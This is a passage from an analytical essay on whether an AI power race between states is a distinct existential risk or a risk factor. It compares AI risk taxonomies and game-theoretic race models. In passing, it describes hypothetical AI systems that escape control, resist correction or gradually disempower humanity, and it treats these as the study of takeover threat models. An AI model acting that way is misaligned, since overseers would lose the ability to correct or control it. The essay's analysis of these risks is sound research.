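Climate change is also both a direct risk and a risk factor. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord puts the direct existential risk from it at about 0.1% over the century and its size as a risk factor at roughly 0.1% to 1%. He told Andy Fitch of the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog that its role as a risk factor "looms even larger than the direct risk it poses".

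The precedent supports treating the race as a serious problem, but it is weaker evidence that the race is a hazard in its own right. A nuclear war directly kills people and can darken the sky. A race is more like the tension in Clare's account, which does its damage through weapons, accidents and wars. To be a hazard itself, competition would have to destroy humanity's potential without an uncontrolled AI, a war or a dictator. Of the four endings imagined for Norland and Velia, only endless competition might do that.

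### Two objections to the idea of risk factors

Almost anything can be called an enormous risk factor, including public neglect of existential risk. If every voter and government gave the subject the attention it deserved, most of the danger might disappear. By that measure, neglect could contribute nearly as much risk as all the hazards on a list of existential risks combined, but adding it to the list would not be very informative.

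Ord told 80,000 Hours that the idea of risk factors is dangerous because people who care about existential risk might use it to justify general work on things like education, which everyone already considers important. Even a very large risk factor can be a poor thing to work on if almost everything affects it, because one person's efforts will then make only a tiny difference.

The objection shows that size alone is not enough reason to put a factor on the list, so the 4 points in the example are no argument for listing the race. But some factors are much more definite than others. A power race has a limited number of participants, who make identifiable decisions about tests, spending and deployment and could agree to change them. It is much harder to say who would have to do what to end public neglect, or how far it could be reduced.

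The other objection is that what counts as a risk factor depends on which problem one is looking at. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum post with a reader's reply, begins by noting that if a race makes loss of control more likely, then learning that control was lost also makes it more likely that there was a race. In the invented example, someone who learned only that humans had lost control of AI should raise the probability of a race from 50% to about 73%. Probabilities alone therefore do not show which of the two is the risk factor.

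The post also describes a hypothetical pandemic that kills much of humanity, followed by a war that destroys what is left of civilisation. People usually call pandemics risks and wars risk factors, but here the war directly causes the final collapse. The reader replies that the difficulty is in defining causation, and that the term "factor" makes sense only in relation to a particular problem. Someone working on biological threats will treat great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan will treat bioterrorism as one.

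We can answer the point about probability with Ord's button, which is about what would happen if someone intervened. Preventing the race would make a later loss of control less likely, but regaining control of the AI would not undo the earlier race. The reader is right about perspective, though. An engineer trying to align Norland's systems will see the race as an outside condition that leaves her too little time, while a diplomat negotiating with Velia will see unsolved alignment as one that makes the race more dangerous.

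But the two of them can still agree that the total risk is 9% as things stand, 5% without the race, 3.5% with alignment solved, and 2% with no race and alignment solved. They can also agree on a rule for catastrophes with several causes, such as assigning each catastrophe to the event that does the most damage. The labels cause trouble only when people use them without first deciding what the list is for.

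### Four tests for a separate entry

Ord's measure can show how much the race matters, but not whether it should be listed as a separate risk. An argument for listing it separately has to show some or all of the following: that the race adds risk not already counted under other entries, that it works through a different kind of mechanism, that it has its own remedies, and that a separate entry would add enough clarity to outweigh the overlap.

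The race in the invented example has no unassigned risk because all three endings are already on the list. With real lists, the answer depends on how broad the existing entries are. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions how much the "unaligned AI" entry in *The Precipice* covers. Ord mainly has in mind an AI system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions systems built to win wars or maximise profits, a slow transfer of power to AI, and deliberate misuse. A race can add very little if the entry includes all of these, but a slow transfer driven by competition may be unassigned if the entry includes only a seizure of control.

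A race has a mechanism different in kind if it can cause catastrophe in a way that the other entries do not describe. A race that makes laboratories careless fails this test, because it produces the same accidents as any other carelessness, only more often. Endless competition between Norland and Velia passes, because neither "misalignment" nor "misuse" explains what goes wrong. A race could also pass without adding to the total risk. If Velia attacks because it fears that Norland is about to become invincible, the deaths count under war, but the explanation has to include the race.

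A factor has its own remedies if people can reduce it through measures they would not take just to address the other entries. Helping a smoker quit may prevent both cancer and heart disease, whereas better cancer treatment does not help if he has heart disease. In the invented example, the race would still contribute 1.5 points after researchers had solved alignment, so preventing it would still be worthwhile. The remedies must also be specific and achievable. Otherwise public neglect would qualify, since more attention would help with every entry.

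Listing an AI-driven power race as a separate risk is justified only if the gain in clarity outweighs the overlap with other entries. A separate entry may draw attention to a cause that affects the whole list, but it can also lead people to add that cause to the total and count the same risk twice. Health statistics largely avoid this problem by reporting risk factors separately from diseases. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* presents the overlap as an opportunity, because a disease with several causes gives people several ways to prevent it. A list of existential risks could likewise record the race in a separate table of factors. Listing the race among the hazards has to be clearer than putting it in that table, not just clearer than leaving it out.

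Great-power war does well on these tests. If a list has no other entry for war, this one covers risk that would otherwise be left out, which Clare estimates at 0.05% to 2%. Great-power war kills people and destroys cities through deliberate attack, and its remedies include arms control and better crisis management. Public neglect does badly because it contributes only to catastrophes that other entries cover, and its remedies are either vague or the same as the ones for those entries.

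Which test matters most depends on the kind of list. In a sum of probabilities, the race can justify its own term only if it adds risk not already assigned to other terms. A taxonomy sorted by cause could include the race because of its mechanism, if that made the taxonomy clear enough to justify the extra entry. For a list of problems to work on, the remedies matter most.

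## Where do AI risk taxonomies put the race?

Researchers have published dozens of taxonomies of AI risks, and they disagree about where the race belongs. Some make it a main class. Others treat it as something that worsens every class of risk, include it in a broad class of structural risks, or do not mention it.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that brings many of these schemes together. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe extracting 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies. They wanted to combine everything into one scheme, but some taxonomies sorted risks by broad causes, such as "diffusion of responsibility", while others sorted them by narrower hazards or harms, such as the use of AI to make weapons. The two kinds of category did not map onto each other, so the researchers built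 two taxonomies.

The AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. It does not record motives, so a company that releases an unsafe system to beat a rival would get the same codes as one that does so out of laziness. The race appears in the repository's taxonomy of hazards and harms, as a subdomain called "competitive dynamics". The same domain covers growing inequality and the energy use of data centres. The entry describes developers or states that hurry to gain an advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The taxonomy puts the unsafe systems themselves in a different domain.

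Competitive dynamics make up 1% of the risks in the database but appear in 21% of the documents. This amounts to roughly 16 risks in 14 documents, so authors who mention the race usually give it a single entry. Slattery and colleagues call the subject relatively underexplored. Exposure to toxic content makes up a larger share of the risks, at 8%, but these percentages depend on how finely authors divide a subject and do not measure danger.

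### A class of its own

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the dangers by type of cause into malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use has an intentional cause, and an AI race has a structural one. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that build them. Rogue AIs are systems that humans cannot control, and the cause of this danger is internal to the AI.

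"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" gives the race its own class because competition can drive people to deploy unsafe AI "despite this being in no one's best interest". In one example, a military leader thinks that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If the leader sees the war as a struggle for survival, accepting the 10% risk may be rational. Nobody wants a catastrophe or has to be careless for one to happen. If the AI did escape control, it would count as a rogue AI, but that label would not explain why the leader took the risk.

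Each class also has its own remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest countering malicious use with better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. They recommend audits and stronger information security for organisational risks, technical research for rogue AIs, and safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI for the race. A treaty between Norland and Velia would be an obvious remedy for the race but an odd one for a weak safety culture. This difference is a good reason to give the race its own class in a list meant to guide action, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe their four classes as "risk sources that warrant intervention".

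The race's separate listing would be a poor reason to give it its own term in a sum of probabilities, because the four sources of risk contribute to one another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a company that spends less on information security because it is racing, and one of its AI systems leaks to someone with malicious intent. In another example, a race and a weak safety culture lead researchers to mistake gains in general capability for gains in safety. Their work speeds up AI development, which leaves less time to learn how to control the systems, and ends in a loss of control.

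Norland's accident belongs in three of the four classes. The race caused the hurry, the skipped tests are an organisational failure, and the system that resists correction is a rogue AI. Anyone who estimated a probability for each class and added them up would count the accident three times. Hendrycks and colleagues do not add probabilities this way, and they say some of the catastrophes they describe are incompatible with one another.

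Their "AI race" also differs somewhat from an AI power race. Much of it concerns companies competing for profit, and it includes mass unemployment and natural selection among AI systems, none of which requires anyone to expect lasting dominance. Their "malicious use" category covers the use of surveillance and censorship to concentrate power irreversibly. If Norland won the race and made its rule permanent, the dictatorship would therefore fall in a different category from the race that produced it.

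### A factor that makes the other risks worse

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, covers much of the same ground but does not make the race one of its main classes. It sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible. People are responsible for misuse, and AI systems for misalignment. Responsibility for systemic risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of larger social and economic systems, is spread across many actors.

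Grey and Segerie put race dynamics in a separate section on "risk amplifiers", because racing worsens all three of their risk categories in different ways. It can give malicious people access to powerful tools before anyone has secured the tools. They mention that language models capable of generating malware became widely available in 2022 and 2023, before robust countermeasures existed. Racing also leaves less time for alignment research and testing. And it can embed AI in important systems before society adapts, as when competition for speed spread algorithmic trading through financial markets without adequate circuit breakers.

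The taxonomies could have classified the race as a systemic risk under their own definition, because it emerges from the behaviour of many actors, none of whom need intend the result. But that would have obscured its effects on misuse and misalignment. Health statistics similarly treat smoking as a risk factor for many diseases.

The list of amplifiers is less orderly than a table of health risks. It also includes accidents, corporate indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. Accidents fit poorly in this list because an accident with an AI system can cause damage directly. The entries also overlap. Grey and Segerie list race dynamics and collective action problems separately, but they describe a "race to the bottom" as a collective action problem in which one company cuts its safety testing, the others follow, and all of them end up with less safety than they would like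 and much the same position in the race.

Their comparison with the pharmaceutical industry is a better argument for treating the race as a factor. Drug companies compete intensely and lose money when a product is late, but they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators require extensive testing and a harmful drug can bring enormous liability. So how dangerous competition is depends on the rules around it. The same race between Norland's and Velia's companies could be much less dangerous if both countries tested AI systems as strictly as drugs.

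*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, presents the race even less like a hazard. Its diagram has boxes for the effects of AI on society and for five sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, pandemics and biotechnology, climate change, natural risks, and unaligned AGI. The arms race appears as arrows rather than a box. These arrows run from relations between states to unaligned AGI and to the diversion of resources away from other existential risks. Other arrows, for great-power war, run from relations between states to nuclear and biological risk.

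Using arrows avoids double counting, because only the boxes at the end need probabilities. But the diagram doesn't show how strong the arrows are, so a government can't use it to decide whether the race deserves more attention than, say, disinformation, which also has arrows.

*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* treats conflict as a risk factor unless it is severe enough to cause extinction or a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. It puts conflict that severe in another branch, among the technologies that strike "the final blow".

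If every catastrophe has one final blow, this rule assigns each catastrophe to a single category. It would hardly ever assign one to an AI power race. The final blow comes from the AI system in Norland's accident and from nuclear weapons in the war.

But in one of the post's entries, "value erosion," competition itself causes the harm. AI makes competitive or evolutionary pressure so strong that humanity becomes essentially powerless, even though people never explicitly lose control to AI systems. Value erosion is one of three kinds of AI-enabled dystopia, along with stable totalitarianism and a disappointing future whose features people lock in too early. The post compares these to the kinds of dystopia in *The Precipice* and calls value erosion an "undesired" one, which nobody wants or enforces.

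A reader proposed moving value erosion to a branch for "long-term AI misuse" and dangerous technology to the branch for risk factors. The post's author agreed with most of the suggestions but defended treating dangerous technology as a source of existential risk in itself, while admitting that the boundary was fuzzy. Calling value erosion misuse seems wrong, at least for the endless competition between Norland and Velia, because neither state has to use AI for a purpose that most people would consider an abuse.

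### Structural risk

The category of structural risk covers cases where no one is obviously to blame and no system has malfunctioned. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace it to Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who in 2019 added it to the two familiar categories of misuse and accident. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. An accident happens when a fault or oversight makes a system behave in unexpected and harmful ways. A structural risk arises when a system "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful".

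The race between Norland and Velia fits this definition because the promise of superintelligence makes each government afraid of coming second. Their rivalry in turn affects how their companies build AI. An old territorial dispute that led both countries to spend more on AI would fit less well, because AI would not have created the pressure to compete.

In 2025, Google DeepMind divided the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. This resembles the earlier scheme, except that it separates misaligned goals from ordinary errors. The race clearly fits under structural risks, but that category is too broad to be very informative. Mass unemployment and the loss of shared standards of truth could be structural risks too, and they have little in common with a race for superintelligence except that no single malicious actor or faulty system explains them. A government that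 wanted to reduce structural risk would still have to decide which structure to change.

Researchers also use the term "structural" in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to describe the kind of cause that makes a race dangerous. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reports that people often use it for risks that develop through feedback loops and cascades, where small failures interact and produce a disproportionate collapse. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe in describing harms from automated processes for which nobody in particular is primarily responsible.

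Norland's accident is structural in the sense that competition helped cause it, but not in the sense that nobody was responsible, because one company built the system and skipped the tests. Whether it involved feedback loops depends on the details. So two researchers could both classify the race under structural risk and still disagree about whether the accident belongs there.

### Sorting by accountability

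Critch and Russell build their whole taxonomy on responsibility. They borrow the method of fault trees from safety engineering. An engineer starts with the failure to avoid and divides the ways it could happen into branches, making sure that the branches cover every possibility. Critch and Russell ask whose actions led to a risk, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types:

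- **Diffusion of responsibility:** no single institution is primarily responsible for the harmful technology.
- **Bigger than expected:** a technology has a much larger effect than its creators foresaw.
- **Worse than expected:** a technology meant to have a large good effect has a bad one.
- **Willful indifference:** its creators do not care enough about the moral consequences.
- **Criminal weaponisation:** criminals turn AI to harmful purposes.
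- **State weaponisation:** states use AI in war or to oppress people.

None of these types is a race, and the four endings for Norland and Velia fall under different types. Norland's permanent rule would count as state weaponisation. Endless competition would count as a diffusion of responsibility. One of Critch and Russell's stories for this type begins with companies that automate their management because slower rivals fail, and ends with an economy that no one can shut down. They list competitive pressure among the forces behind it. Velia's strike on the data centres doesn't clearly fit any type unless its missiles use AI.

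The accident is the hardest to classify. If Norland's company believed its system was safe, the result was worse than expected. If it knew the danger and did not care, that was willful indifference. But if its managers knew the danger and cared a great deal, and launched anyway because they thought a victory for Velia would be worse, "indifference" is the wrong word. A taxonomy of accountability can record that they acted deliberately, but not that they did so because of the race.

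Critch and Russell think a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it "reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions". They give the example of dividing all risks by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would be exhaustive but useless. They do not claim that their own scheme is the only good one.

By this standard, the AI race class in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme does fairly well. It points directly to international coordination as a response, which someone who thinks only about rogue AI might overlook. It is less clear that the class reveals new risks. Someone whose list already included misaligned AI, war and tyranny would mainly learn why they might happen together. Such a list could easily miss endless competition, though.

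Critch and Russell propose different remedies for competition depending on which type of risk it falls under. For diffusion of responsibility, they propose regulating algorithms as strictly as food and drugs and creating institutions to monitor the global effects of automated systems. For state weaponisation, they suggest AI tools that help countries negotiate and technical ways to share control of powerful systems. A power race between two states might need all of these. Someone who looked up only "diffusion of responsibility" would miss the proposals about sharing control, which seem the most relevant to governments that each fear the other will control superintelligence.

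### A step before the hazard

Chin tries to trace each danger from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous biological capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. The method also works reasonably well for a sudden loss of control, where the hazard is a superintelligent AI.

It works less well for geopolitical risk, the category that includes the race. Chin gives "destabilized geopolitical environment" as the hazard, writes that any event could trigger the harm, and lists international conflict and war as the consequences. Chin attributes the difficulty to this being a second-order effect, since the harm comes from the competition to develop AI and not directly from anything an AI system does. The hazard also differs from most others in the paper because an unstable world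 is undesirable in itself, whereas a model that knows a lot of biology can help with medical research.

In this scheme, the race comes a step before the hazard, as the cause of unstable relations between countries. Chin concludes that the remedies have more to do with how governments manage those relations than with how companies develop AI. This separation is too sharp for an accident like Norland's. Chin says the main safeguards against a sudden loss of control must come early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Norland would find it much easier to halt if it trusted Velia to do the same. But the race appears only in the pathway to war, so a reader who looked only at the pathway to loss of control would miss this.

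### Official lists

According to Chin, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The race is not among them. The EU's AI Act makes it hard to include, because it defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", and a race is a relation between developers. The Act also lists conditions that influence systemic risks, including a model's reliability, autonomy and access to tools, and the way its developer releases it. Competition is not among these either, although the list ends with "other factors".

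This omission makes sense because the code is addressed to companies and covers what they should look for in their own models. A company can test whether its model helps people make weapons and refuse to release one that does, but it has no such test for the race and can't end the race alone. The omission therefore doesn't imply that European officials think the race is harmless.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses the Act's definition but draws its 13 categories from 86 academic documents. Arms races come under "security", along with cyber warfare and geopolitical instability. The race between Norland and Velia would therefore be a security risk, while a loss of control, rule by one side and a nuclear war would come under "control", "power" and "warfare" respectively. The taxonomy was meant to document what academics had written,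 without judging whether any of the risks were plausible.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit in Britain, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A race would fit best under systemic risks, but has no heading of its own at that level. According to Chin, a Chinese framework distinguishes risks inherent in AI models, data and systems from risks in their applications, and one American framework describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI without prescribing types of risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a list much like the EU's, with weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

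These lists help decide what developers should test, but they are weak evidence about whether the race is a separate existential risk. The governments taking part in a power race are among those who could do most about it, and a list of duties for companies is an odd place to record what governments should do.

### The principle decides the place

The table sets the main schemes side by side.

| Taxonomy | Principle of division | Classes | Place of the race |
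|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Kind of cause | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | A class of its own |
| Grey and Segerie | Who or what is mainly responsible | Misuse, misalignment, systemic risks | Outside the classes, as an amplifier |
| *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* | How AI contributes to the catastrophe | Misaligned AI, other sources of existential risk, risk factors, suffering from conflict between AI systems | Conflict usually a factor; value erosion a form of dystopia |
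| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Hazard, with causes shown separately | Nuclear, biological, climate, natural, unaligned AGI | A set of causal links |
| Google DeepMind | Source of the harm | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Fits under structural risks |
| Critch and Russell | Accountability | Six types, from diffusion of responsibility to state weaponisation | No class; competition mainly under diffusion of responsibility |
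| Slattery and colleagues | Hazard or harm, in the domain taxonomy | Seven domains | A subdomain of socioeconomic and environmental harms |
| Chin | Pathway from hazard to harm | Six catastrophic risks | A step before the hazard in geopolitical risk |
| Uuk and colleagues | Area of society at risk | 13 categories | Part of security |
| EU Code of Practice | Dangers from a model's capabilities | Four systemic risks | Absent |

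Most of the disagreement comes from how each taxonomy divides risks, so these authors could agree on every fact about Norland and Velia and still put the race in different places. A list of dangerous capabilities leaves the race out because a race is not a capability, and Kasirzadeh's division of AI catastrophes into decisive and accumulative ones would have no class for it either. A list of causes can include it, while a list based on accountability splits its results among several types of culprit.

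The taxonomies of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Grey and Segerie are only an apparent exception. Both sort by cause, but they treat the race differently because they sort by different kinds of cause. Hendrycks and colleagues sort by the kind of condition that leads to the harm, and competition reasonably counts as one. Grey and Segerie sort by who or what is responsible for the harm, and then set aside anything that worsens all their categories. Norland's accident could therefore be attributed to the race in the first taxonomy, but would be attributed to the AI system in the second.

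We therefore can't tell whether the race adds risk of its own to the total from whether one of these taxonomies gives it a separate class or calls it an amplifier. Counting the taxonomies that include the race would mostly measure how many of them sort by cause.

Endless competition is different because it raises a question about what could happen as well as how to label it. Hendrycks and colleagues, Critch and Russell, and *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* all describe how competition could gradually take decisions away from humans. Each labels this differently, but none of their accounts requires an AI system to seize power or a person to intend harm.

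## How does racing make loss of control more likely?

A company that has built a powerful AI system can release it now or spend a few more months testing it. Testing makes humans less likely to lose control of the system, but it also gives rivals time to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this choice mathematically, and later researchers have extended the model.

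### A leader with a rival close behind

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

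Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can do one of two things:

- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI works with probability s, so the second team expects s(1 − e).
- **Overtake.** The second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI then works with a probability of almost s − d, which is also its expected payoff.

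Overtaking benefits the second team if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as d/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If it takes more precautions than that, it loses the race.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff by staying behind, because it has a 0.4 chance of avoiding disaster and a payoff of 0.5 if the leader wins safely. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could overtake with a safety level of almost 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind, so it would choose to overtake.

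With the same lead, enmity of 1 raises the chance of disaster to 80%, and enmity of 0.2 lowers it to zero. A power race has high enmity almost by definition, because the loser expects the winner to dominate it. Norland and Velia each fear the other's rule more than an accident, which would put enmity above 1, outside the range that Armstrong and colleagues consider. By the same reasoning, the second team still cannot cut its safety below zero, so a leader who is 0.2 ahead can always keep a safety level of 0.2 and still win. The chance of disaster therefore stays at 80% however high enmity goes.

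### The number of teams and what they know

A lead of 0.2 is only one possibility, so Armstrong and colleagues find the average danger by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and a team gains little by cutting corners, but risk-taking matters more when µ is small. The researchers compare teams that know everyone's capabilities with teams that know only their own and teams that know nobody's, not even their own.

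Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 6 | 5 teams, µ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has an extra reason to gamble. The paper's abstract goes further and says the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. But in the results, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the first two columns.

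Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. These teams take risks only if they are weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. That becomes less likely as more teams join, so the risk falls from 2% to 0.5% in the middle row.

It is hard to say which row describes the real race. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how difficult AI would be to build. Developers know more about that now, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Norland probably has a rough and possibly mistaken idea of how far ahead it is.

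### Luck and desperate laggards

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one of two states has a lead of k in its score, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck stops affecting who wins, and the leader's safety level returns to d/e. As m approaches zero, reducing safety hardly improves a state's chances, so both states choose complete safety.

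More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In one set of calculations with high enmity, two states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than keeping them secret if decisiveness (m) is below about 6, but less safe if it is higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible and of how long it would take to build. If AI follows the same pattern, the incentive to cut safety will be strongest near the end of the race, when the systems are also most capable. The Manhattan Project illustrates the model but does not test it, because nobody can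 measure decisiveness in that case.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's experiments are dangerous too, both states take fewer precautions, because each state's own precautions do less to protect it. Assuming that either state can cause a disaster seems more realistic for AI, since a system could escape from Velia's laboratory even if Norland was about to win.

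*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time in which two states gradually learn about a technology and, in each period, can deploy it or wait. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is most dangerous when the two sides are level, because a lead of zero means no precautions at all. Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a gap. If enmity is high and the state that is behind has a reasonable chance of winning with what it has, it deploys a technology it barely understands. If it had caught up, it could have competed just as well with a version it understood better. But if it is too far behind to have much chance, or does not mind losing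 very much, it waits, which makes the gap safer than a tie.

There is a little experimental evidence that developers who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is very different from a decision about superintelligence, but the result suggests that the incentive described in mathematical models also affects real people.

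*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that safety research can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of its numerical examples, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. Both states always deploy the most powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start deploying a version they had previously held back. Further improvements would lower the risk again. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful. It is more likely to help at high enmity, because the states may already be deploying their most dangerous systems.

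### Less time to learn

A race can also make loss of control more likely even if no one skips a test, because it leaves less time for safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Only one company can come first, but a loss of control would destroy the prospects of all three.

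Three companies racing each other finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best pace for all three together, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. The difference comes mostly from what researchers learn in the extra time. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds.

The figures for the race, 18 months and 75%, are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted the model until racing companies chose that speed. The model produced the figures for the common rule, but they depend on those assumptions and on how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative.

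The model is more useful for separating two reasons companies hurry. They want the prize for coming first, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan removes these reasons one at a time and averages the results from both orders, because the order affects how much each reason contributes. By this measure, the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The prize in this model is commercial leadership, so companies can have a strong incentive to race even if none of them expects to dominate the world, and a power race would add a larger prize.

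Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their technical findings immediately, because in Gan's model each discovery would then help every company equally and none could get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that evenly matched teams are the most dangerous, because in their model a team that is level with its rivals can still get ahead by dropping its precautions. Sharing technical findings can therefore remove the reason to race, even though knowing how capable a rival is can make a race worse.

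### When competition does not reduce safety

In these models, competition does not reduce safety if the leader is far enough ahead, the competitors do not much mind losing, or cutting corners hardly affects who wins. Safety can also remain unaffected if the danger is large enough to frighten everyone.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, suppose the two states are level and both are waiting until the technology is safe. Each has an even chance of losing the race, and the harm from losing equals enmity, e. If e is 0.3, each state's expected loss is 0.15. Suppose one state could deploy a weak version early, with a 10% chance of ending the race at once. Deploying would reduce its expected loss by 10%, or 0.015. But if the weak version has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, which counts as a loss of 1, deploying would also add an expected loss of 0.02. The state therefore waits, provided the more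 powerful version is also too risky to deploy. Its rival reasons the same way, so they race to understand the technology, with no risk of disaster. This assumes that a safe version exists and that both states can recognise it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two companies that choose how fast to advance and share a risk of disaster whenever capabilities get ahead of safety. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, pacing themselves is an equilibrium but racing is not, meaning that if both raced, at least one would do better by changing course. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so what each company does depends on what it expects the other to do.

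The middle case differs from the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, where racing was always the better choice. There, a state that raced while the other held back had a payoff of 4. If the danger of racing lowered that to 2.5, less than the 3 for mutual restraint, each state would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do so. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies game theory to this choice for the United States and China. According to RAND's summary, fear of giving the other a decisive edge pushes each country to go as fast as possible, but they can cooperate if both decide that the risks of speed outweigh the advantage of being first. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), however, finds that although mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth,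 the dominant equilibrium is for the two countries to sabotage each other.

The competitors' beliefs about the danger therefore matter as much as the danger itself. If Norland's leaders think the chance of losing control is 1% when it is really 30%, they will race when they should stop.

Slowing down can even increase the risk. In one case of Gan's model, the danger comes only from having a dangerous system in use, not from the jump to a more capable one, so slower development leaves people exposed for longer. A pause helps only if researchers learn enough during it to make up for the extra exposure.

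### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the formula d/e implies, since a developer with a small lead can take few precautions. But changing a promise does not show that Anthropic skipped any particular test.

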